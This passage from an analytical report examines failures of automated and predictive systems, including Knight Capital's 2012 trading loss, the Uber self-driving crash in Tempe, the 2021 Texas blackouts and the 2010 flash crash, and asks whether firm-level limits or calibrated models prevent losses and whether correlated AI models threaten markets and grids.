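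The old code, called Power Peg, contained a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 they wrote new code to replace it and reused a Power Peg setting to switch the new code on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers.

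When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 small orders, Knight made over four million trades. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

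Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, a system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account for unmatched trades but couldn't tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, which started Power Peg there too.

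The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the combined value of its positions, which would be $140,000 on a $2 million position. Even a control that took a minute to react would have held the position to about $150 million and the loss to roughly $10 million.

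The Market Access Rule was already in force and required such a control. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls, but mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one desk traded on leftover test data, and it responded by fixing that desk's system. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses reached a limit, so the firm knew how to build the control it lacked. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule.

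### The Tempe crash: a wrong prediction and a disabled brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's system was driving at the time.

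The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The table shows how the system classified her and the path it predicted for her, according to the NTSB reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
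| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that she had been walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design didn't consider people who cross outside a crosswalk. A learned model typically classifies objects from sensor data, but the system's designers chose the rule that discarded earlier positions.

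The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking, the system did nothing for one second, not even warn the operator, while it checked the danger or waited for the operator to act. After that, it braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

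The operator was watching a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and steered 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Full braking when the suppression began could still have slowed the car greatly before it hit her. The car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact, and police determined that it could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to work, it would have hit her at roughly 15 miles per hour.

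The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

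A better prediction might also have been enough. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is also a company's assessment of its own product, made after it knew what had gone wrong.

The system could have acted on its own uncertainty without identifying the woman. It changed its classification more than half a dozen times in about four seconds, a good sign that its predictions were unreliable. If it had braked gently, at 2 m/s², after the second change, the car would have arrived more than a second later and at about 20 miles per hour. At a normal walking pace, she would have been nearly two metres further on and might have been clear of the car.

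Uber's test record gave little information about the chance of a death. Its cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles in total. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, showing that the cars were as safe as human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which left no one in the car to check on the operator. It rarely used its recordings to check whether operators were watching the road.

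### Texas in February 2021: the forecast was wrong, but the supply was worse

In February 2021, extreme cold hit Texas, and ERCOT had to disconnect customers for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power. At least 210 died, most of them from causes connected to the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

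ERCOT forecast peak demand for winter 2020–21 using a statistical analysis of past winter peaks, the weather during them and economic conditions. There is no indication that a learned model produced the forecast. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint investigation by the federal energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability body NERC, ERCOT expected a peak of 57,699 MW in a normal winter. Its extreme case was 67,208 MW, which it gave demand a 10% chance of exceeding. The investigators estimate that demand on 15 February would have reached 76,819 MW if everyone had been connected.

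The extreme case was meant to fail one winter in ten, so a single failure doesn't show that the forecast was badly calibrated. The size of the miss is more informative, because a bell curve that fits ERCOT's two figures would produce a peak of 76,819 MW only about once in 200 winters. Texas may have been very unlucky, but it seems more likely that the curve was too narrow.

The forecast improved rapidly as the storm approached.

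| When ERCOT made the forecast | Shortfall against estimated peak demand on 15 February |
|---|---|
| Before winter, normal case | 19,120 MW |
| Before winter, extreme case | 9,611 MW |
| Five days ahead | About 6,900 MW |
| Three days ahead | About 3,200 MW |
| Two days ahead | About 280 MW |
| One day ahead | About 40 MW |

The forecast made a day ahead was off by 0.05%, but the blackouts still happened. Power plants had frozen or run out of natural gas, partly because gas wells had frozen. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was unavailable. T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event* gives ERCOT's own count of the peak as 51,173 MW, of which 54% was due to the weather.

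ERCOT's forecast of these outages was much worse than its forecast of demand. Its most severe winter scenario assumed 82,513 MW of supply, 13,953 MW of outages and the extreme peak in demand, which left 1,352 MW to spare. Replacing the forecast demand with the estimated demand gives a shortage of about 8,300 MW. Replacing the assumed outages with the actual outages instead gives a shortage of about 18,700 MW. These results are rough because the actual outage figure, 34,000 MW, is a two-day average, but the error about supply was about twice as large as the error about demand.

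No limit on ERCOT's actions could have replaced the missing power. ERCOT's last resort was to disconnect customers, and this saved the grid. Early on 15 February, operators had nine minutes to stop a fall in frequency from switching off another 17,000 MW of power plants, which could have blacked out the whole system. But some of the disconnections cut power to gas facilities that supplied the power plants, because most of those facilities weren't on the list of customers to protect.

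The missing protection was a requirement that power plants prepare for cold. Federal investigators had recommended such preparation after a similar event in 2011 but could not compel it. Ten years later, 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winter plan. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, 81% of the outages due to freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum the owner said the plant was designed for, so the stated operating domains were wrong.

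### What each requirement would have changed

The investigators and companies established the causes in the table below. The last three columns are judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

| Case | Main cause | Calibrated confidence | Hard limit or fallback | Independent validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Forecast error larger than Zillow had assumed | Lower offers or fewer purchases | Holding purchases to the level of sales would have cut the loss by about two-thirds | Reviewers could have tested forecasts over the time it took to resell a house |
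| Knight | Old code and an unconnected limit | No effect | Would have prevented nearly all of the loss | A test of a faulty router would have exposed the gap |
| Tempe | Unstable classification and suppressed braking | The car could have slowed four seconds earlier | Volvo's braking would probably have saved her | Reviewers could have asked about people crossing outside crosswalks |
| Texas | Frozen plants and gas supplies | A higher extreme case, useful only if owners acted on it | Enforced cold-weather standards would have kept more plants running | Reviewers could have added the missing scenario |

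The missing scenario in Texas is a good example of what a reviewer can find with little work. ERCOT had one scenario with little wind and another with extreme demand and many outages, but none that combined all three. FERC and NERC calculate that this combination would have shown a shortage of 3,927 MW. A reviewer could have worked that out before the winter from figures ERCOT had already published, though the result would still have been far below the actual shortage.

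Knight's loss shows that calibrated predictions can't be sufficient, since a firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars without predicting anything. Citigroup's $444 billion order in 2022 is similar evidence, since it began with a typing error. The Texas blackouts are the best evidence against relying on limits alone, because people in a freezing house can't safely go without electricity, whereas a trader can safely send no orders.

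Zillow lost about 8% of roughly $3.9 billion in three months, if the loss relates to the homes it bought that quarter, and Knight lost about 7% of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. Zillow was selling about 33 homes a day, so within a week it had more than 200 prices to compare with its forecasts, although it had made those forecasts months earlier. A company in that position can find a bad model by checking calibration and then buy less. A firm that can lose money as quickly as Knight did needs a control that works even if nobody has noticed the problem.

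In three of the four cases, protection existed but wasn't in force. Knight's $2 million limit was disconnected, the Volvo's emergency brake was disabled, and the Texas power plants had received ten years of advice about winter that they were free to ignore. JPMorgan's executives raised a limit that the London Whale's trades had breached, and Two Sigma waited years to fix a weakness its employees had reported. This suggests that requiring limits does little unless someone regularly tests that they work. Missing limits also seem to be the better general explanation for why losses become large, though a wrong prediction started two of the four cases.

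Four cases, especially famous ones, can't show how common each cause is. The 2010 crash in US shares raises the separate problem of many firms' programs reacting to one another.

### Why the public record of trading losses is biased

Few publicly known trading losses can be traced to a learned model's error. One of the closest examples is a lawsuit Bloomberg reported in 2019. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, had put money into a fund that used an AI system to predict US share futures from news and social media. The fund lost more than $20 million in one day in February 2018. Li claimed that the manager, Tyndaris, had exaggerated what the system could do, which Tyndaris denied. The loss came when a stop-loss order closed the position, so even this case involves a limit as well as a prediction.

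Learned models may lose money in trading more often than the shortage of cases suggests, because a firm that trades with its own money usually has no duty to explain a loss to the public. It also has good reasons not to, since its models are trade secrets and admitting that one failed could worry lenders and help competitors. If a model stops working, the firm can switch it off and absorb the loss without anyone outside learning the cause.

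Regulators' records heavily over-represent losses from faulty controls because the rules are about controls. The SEC could act against Knight because Rule 15c3-5 requires a firm to keep its orders within set thresholds. If Knight had lost $460 million on bad forecasts while staying within adequate thresholds, it would not have broken that rule, and the SEC would have had no such enforcement order to publish.

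This bias can be strong. Suppose trading firms suffer 100 large losses, 60 from model errors and 40 from faulty controls. If the public learns the cause of one in 20 of the losses from model errors and half of those from faulty controls, the public record contains three model errors and 20 control failures. A reader who treats that record as representative will conclude that 87% of large losses come from faulty controls, when the true figure is 40%.

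If a model makes a serious mistake but a position cap holds the loss to $400,000, usually nobody writes a public report. A list of large losses therefore covers mostly firms whose limits failed or didn't exist. This is some evidence that limits work, but such a list can't show how often models go badly wrong.

### What data would settle the question

Regulators could collect the missing cases confidentially, as NASA does with the reports that pilots file about near-misses. Trading firms would report every incident above a fixed size, including those that a control stopped before they became expensive. For each one, a useful report would contain:

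- the model's forecasts and stated uncertainty, as recorded before the outcome;
- the orders the firm sent and the positions it held;
- the limits in force, and the time at which each one acted or failed to act;
- the loss, and what the firm did afterwards.

With these records, analysts could replay each incident twice, first with the firm's forecasts and a standard set of limits, then without the limits but with the program trading only when a calibrated version of the model's confidence justified it. The first replay is easier because analysts only have to stop the firm's actual orders where the limits would have stopped them. For the second, they have to work out which orders the program would have sent instead and how prices would have responded.

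The analysts would have to choose the limits and the calibration method before looking at the incidents, since anyone can pick a cap that would have stopped a loss they already know about. The judgements about Zillow and Tempe above have the same weakness, because they were made with hindsight.

A modest number of incidents would be enough for a rough answer. Suppose that in 24 of 30 large losses the standard limits would have prevented most of the damage and calibrated confidence would not. If each remedy were equally likely to be the one that worked, a result this favourable to limits would occur less than once in 1,000 times. Incidents that both remedies would have prevented, possibly including the Tempe crash, would have to be counted separately because they don't favour either side.

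The replay would also have to include ordinary trading days, so that the analysts could measure how many profitable trades each remedy blocks.

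## Do safe firms and plants make a safe market or grid?

Nearly every requirement discussed so far applies to one firm or one installation. A position cap protects the firm that sets it, and a validation report covers one bank's models. But trading firms share a market and power plants share a grid, so several of them can make the same mistake at once, and one firm's attempt to protect itself can hurt the others. A market can therefore crash even if regulators have checked every firm and found nothing wrong.

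### Why twenty models can be worth three

Suppose 20 trading firms each use a learned model whose forecast errors have a spread (standard deviation) of σ. If the errors are independent, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, and they mostly cancel. The average error then has a spread of σ/√20, or 0.22σ. If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the spread of the average over n models is

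σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 20 models' errors each have standard deviation σ and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation of their average error is 0.58σ. With 1,000 such models, it would still be 0.55σ. Three models with independent errors would do as well as the 20 correlated ones. Correlated errors also weaken majority votes among redundant programs.

The average error matters because prices respond to the total of all orders. Suppose each firm mistakenly buys $10 million of a share when its forecast is too high by σ, and proportionally more or less for other errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the firms together buy more than $200 million by mistake about once in 260,000 forecasts. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, this happens about once in 24 forecasts. A regulator who examined each firm separately would see no difference between the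 two cases.

Language models may be much more alike than this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a measurement in which ten forecasters in a prediction market, all built on language models, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. It also cites a simulated market in which traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and more capable models acted more alike. Fast trading firms mostly train their own models on their own data, so the correlation between their models could be far lower, but nobody outside the firms knows what it is.

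Shared errors can also undermine each firm's fallback. In the earlier example, a firm that could sell $10 million a minute while the price fell 2% a minute lost about $1 million closing a $31.6 million position. If five such firms sell to the same buyers at once, each can sell only $2 million a minute and loses about $5 million, even if the price falls no faster. Each firm's limit was right only if no other firm was selling at the same time.

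### August 2007: similar portfolios

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the world reported record losses. Most of the losses were at *market-neutral* funds, which use statistical rules to buy shares that look cheap and sell borrowed shares that look expensive. They do both in roughly equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect these funds. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

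Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind and proposed an explanation:

1. At least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral.
2. It sold its cheap shares and bought back its expensive ones, which pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings.
3. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions to reduce risk, which moved prices further.

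Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, owns $400 million of shares and has sold $400 million of borrowed ones. Its rule limits its total positions to eight times its capital. If the first group falls 2% and the second rises 2%, the fund loses $16 million. It now has $84 million, so the rule allows only $672 million of positions, and the fund has to close $128 million of them. The rule is prudent for one fund, but if ten similar funds follow it, they have to close $1.28 billion of positions in the same shares and in the same direction.

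Khandani and Lo (2011) later used transaction records to date the selling. They found a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally profit by trading against temporary price moves also withdrew money, so there were fewer buyers for what the funds sold.

This account fits the evidence, but Khandani and Lo inferred it from prices and simulations, not from the funds' own records. Nobody has shown that machine learning caused the losses. Under this account, the losses could have happened even if every fund's forecast was right in the long run, as long as many funds held the same assets and had to sell them at the same time.

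### 6 May 2010: what each firm's caution did to the market

The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) gives the conclusions of staff at the two US market regulators, of which the CFTC regulates futures. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. Prices were already falling on May 6 because of the European debt crisis, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual. The main events, in New York time, were as follows.

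1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion. Mother Jones (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their positions. Volume rose, so the selling program sped up.
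3. The price of the E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning.
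5. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price then stabilised and soon began to rise.
6. In the stock market, many firms' programs had paused themselves because prices had moved too far. Some firms stayed out altogether. With few buyers left, some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000.
7. By about 3:00, most prices had recovered. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where they had been at 2:40.

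The S&P 500 fell as much as 8.58% below the previous day's close and ended the day 3.30% below it, according to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010).

The selling program treated trading volume as a sign that buyers were available. If two firms pass 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, volume rises by 10,000 and the program sells another 900, although no new buyer has appeared.

Two ordinary safety measures, high-frequency traders' small positions and automatic pauses in the stock market, then made the fall worse. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the fast traders and market makers in the E-mini never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, worth about $330 million. They could not absorb a $4.1 billion sale, however carefully each managed its own risk. In the stock market, a firm that sees prices drop 5% in minutes has good reason to pause, because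 its data may be wrong. But when many firms pause together, the remaining sellers cannot find buyers.

The causes are still disputed. CME, which owns the exchange, replied that the fund's orders were a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of volume while they were being executed. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same contract.

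The crash also gives some support to the view that firm-level limits are enough, since a minimum price in the selling program would have slowed or stopped the sale. But that limit would have depended on one firm's settings, which the other firms had no way to check. Here, too, nobody has shown that machine learning played a part, and the selling program followed a fixed rule.

### Learning programs that all run for the exit

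So far, researchers can test learned traders only in simulations, because real firms don't publish what their models do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaces the investors in a mutual fund with programs. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 choose whether to withdraw their money now or stay. Withdrawing now pays 1, and staying pays up to 2θ, where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1. Each withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, so staying pays less when others leave.

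If θ is below 0.5, everyone should leave. If θ is above about 0.77, staying is better even if everyone else leaves. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

Anand and colleagues tried two kinds of program. *Q-learning* programs choose actions by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of each action's reward. The others were copies of a DeepSeek language model that reasoned through a written description of the game.

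| Setting | Q-learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ, and the payment is certain | All leave below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Some leave and some stay when θ is between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund pays with probability θ and otherwise pays nothing | Nearly all leave, even when θ is high | Almost no change |
| Each program sees a slightly different estimate of θ, and the payment is certain | Some leave and some stay, with too many leaving | Close to the theoretical prediction |

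The second row is the most worrying, because the average payment from staying is the same as in the first. A Q-learning program replaces its old estimate with 90% of that estimate plus 10% of the latest payment. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody leaves, so staying pays 2 four times out of five, or 1.6 on average. After five defaults in a row, the estimate drops from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1, and the program starts to leave. Any five consecutive rounds have a one in 3,125 chance of all being defaults, but the programs trained for 500,000 rounds. Once a program leaves, it rarely tries staying again, so it rarely learns that its estimate is too low. Its departure also lowers the payment for those that stay.

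These programs learned the same wrong lesson because they used the same learning method and had the same bad experiences. They shared no code and had no instructions to copy one another. In the third row, small differences in information were enough to prevent a complete run.

The simulation is far from a real market. It has no prices or buyers, it uses one language model, and a firm would probably stop a program that kept turning down 1.6 for 1. But it shows that a group of learning programs can cause a run that their own average returns don't justify.

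### What central banks and the IMF have said

The Bank of England warned about similar behaviour several times in 2026. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Committee member Jonathan Hall added that agents might collude or threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

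Firms can also share a supplier. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Accelerate the Next Financial Crisis, Bank of England Warns* reports the Bank of England's concern that many banks rely on a few cloud companies and AI developers, so a failure at one of them could disrupt several banks at once.

These are warnings about what could happen. The closest recent event is the fall in AI companies' shares in July 2026. The Bank of England said in September that investors had amplified the fall by unwinding stretched positions, but that it had not spread to core markets (The Straits Times, *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*). The episode resembles August 2007 more than it resembles a failure of trading models.

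The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, compared with less than once a year for most actively managed share funds. Several of the AI-driven funds traded more during the turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF saw as a possible sign of herding, though more trading doesn't by itself show that the funds traded in the same direction.

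Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Breeden has signalled AI agents may need their own rules. But the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wants to understand and test the systems before regulating them.

### The case that AI makes markets steadier

People copy one another too, and AI may do so less. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who repeated a classic test of herding with language models in place of financial professionals. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants did. The models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, and the professionals 46% to 51%. The models ignored their clue to follow the crowd in 0% to 9% of decisions, and the professionals in about 20%.

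This is good evidence that language models don't simply imitate. However, the experiment gives each participant a separate clue. If 20 firms ask the same model to read the same news, their clues will be nearly identical, and models that follow them will all trade the same way. Hansen and Lee also found that the models could herd when told explicitly to maximise profit.

Older evidence suggests that automation helps trading in normal times. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's move to automated quotes in 2003 and found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares, which saves investors money on every trade. But a narrower gap is little evidence that offers to buy and sell will still be there in a panic, and on 6 May 2010 many were not.

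*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) combines the two positions, proposing that AI agents are more likely to improve prices when their models, data and goals differ, and more likely to cause herding when they turn decisions into orders quickly and at the same time.

It is hard to judge from ordinary days how varied models are, because in theory they can look different on average while agreeing closely in a crisis, as *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues. Simulations can't show whether AI models behave alike if they assume it from the start. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents receive correlated information and human agents receive independent information, so it assumes the AI agents are similar rather than showing that they are.

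### Price bands and trading halts

Exchanges can limit the damage without knowing any firm's model. A *price band* blocks trades too far from a share's recent average price. With a 5% band, a share averaging $40 can't trade below $38 until the average moves. Such a band would have prevented the one-cent trades of May 2010. A joint committee of advisers to the CFTC and SEC recommended price bands after the crash, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, and US exchanges adopted them.

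A *market-wide halt* stops trading in all shares. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. In May 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell 9.16% at its lowest, so no halt occurred.

The best evidence that halts calm markets is the five-second pause in the E-mini. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and that the exchange then restarted trading with an auction. This gave buyers time to respond while the selling program could not push the price down further. But this is one case, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

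The four US market-wide halts of March 2020 are less encouraging. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered each one, and the index closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0% on three of those days and 5.2% on the fourth. Nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts.

The prospect of a trading halt can also speed up selling. Suppose an investor has to raise cash today. Selling now costs her 0.5% of the value of her shares, and missing the payment because the market has closed costs 5%. She should sell now if the chance of a closure is above 10%. As prices fall toward the threshold that triggers a halt, that chance rises, more investors decide to sell now, and their sales push prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

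China's experience in January 2016 fits this reasoning. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January, it closed within half an hour of opening, minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute pause. The authorities suspended the rules that night. Prices might have fallen anyway, but investors who had seen the first closure had a clear reason to sell quickly the next time prices dropped sharply.

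The difference between the E-mini and Chinese halts suggests that halts work better when they are short, when traders know they can sell afterwards, and when the next threshold is far away. Halts also don't create buyers, and The Trade reports that the same US committee considered circuit breakers insufficient because firms had too little incentive to keep offering to trade in bad conditions. Learned models could make halts less effective, since a program trained on past halts might learn to sell just before the next one.

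### Power grids and the weather they share

Grid operators already plan for the whole system, commonly by requiring that the grid survive the sudden loss of any single large plant or line. They can check this because they see the entire grid, whereas no one in the stock market sees every firm's positions and limits as they change.

Operators also keep a *reserve margin*, the amount by which available capacity exceeds expected peak demand. Before the February 2021 blackouts, ERCOT's margin was 43% based on its forecast for a normal winter, but it wasn't enough because so many plants failed together.

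Suppose a grid has 100 plants of 800 MW, each with a 10% chance of being out of service. If the failures are independent, the grid loses 8,000 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 2,400 MW. A loss of 34,000 MW, the average during the Texas crisis, would be nearly 11 standard deviations above the mean and would effectively never happen. But if a severe freeze raises every plant's chance of failure to 40%, the expected loss is 32,000 MW, so the risk of a blackout is roughly the risk of a severe freeze. Neighbouring grids are also least able to help during a freeze, and grids next to Texas had to disconnect customers in the week of the Texas crisis.

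Forecast errors can coincide for the same reason. Suppose seven demand models all use one weather forecast. The error in that forecast shifts all seven predictions together, with a standard deviation of 1.5%, and each model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1%. A single model's total error then has a standard deviation of 1.80%. Averaging the seven predictions reduces it only to 1.55%, because all seven share the weather error. If the forecast is several degrees too warm before a cold night, all seven models will underestimate demand.

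Direct measurements of this effect in demand forecasts seem scarce, but studies of wind power show the same pattern. Focken, Lange and colleagues (2002) found that combining German wind farms across a region reduces the forecast error, but that adding more farms within the same region soon stops helping. Shocks other than weather can also push errors in the same direction, as the 2020 lockdowns did for demand forecasts in California and Germany.

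Automated devices could create similar problems within a grid. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how AI agents that trade electricity for households could herd, much as traders do. If 100,000 home batteries each draw 5 kW when the same forecast predicts a price rise, demand jumps by 500 MW. No single battery is dangerous, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the risk. So far, this scenario has not been observed.

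### What would settle the question

For markets, supervisors would need accurately timestamped forecasts and orders from many firms, and would have to keep them confidential. They could then calculate how many independent models the firms' models are equivalent to, separately for calm and stressed days. Twenty models with an error correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If the number stayed near ten in a crisis, firm-by-firm supervision would be much easier to defend. If it fell to three, supervisors would have good reason to limit how many firms rely on the same model or data, or to test firms together.

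Researchers could run a cleaner test when several firms switch to the same supplier's model and others don't. They could measure whether the trades of the firms that switched become more alike. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* proposes the hypothesis that institutions with common technology suppliers respond to markets more similarly.

Halts are harder to test because they are rare. Researchers could compare how fast prices fell just before a threshold with how fast they fell through the same level when the threshold was set elsewhere. The United States lowered its first threshold from 10% to 7% in 2013, but prices fell far enough to compare on very few days before or after the change.

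Grid operators could get an answer soonest, by rerunning past demand forecasts with the actual weather in place of the weather forecast and comparing errors across models and regions. If most of the correlation between errors disappeared, shared weather inputs would be the cause, and operators should add reserve for that risk or use several weather forecasts. If it remained, the models would share some other weakness, such as similar training data.
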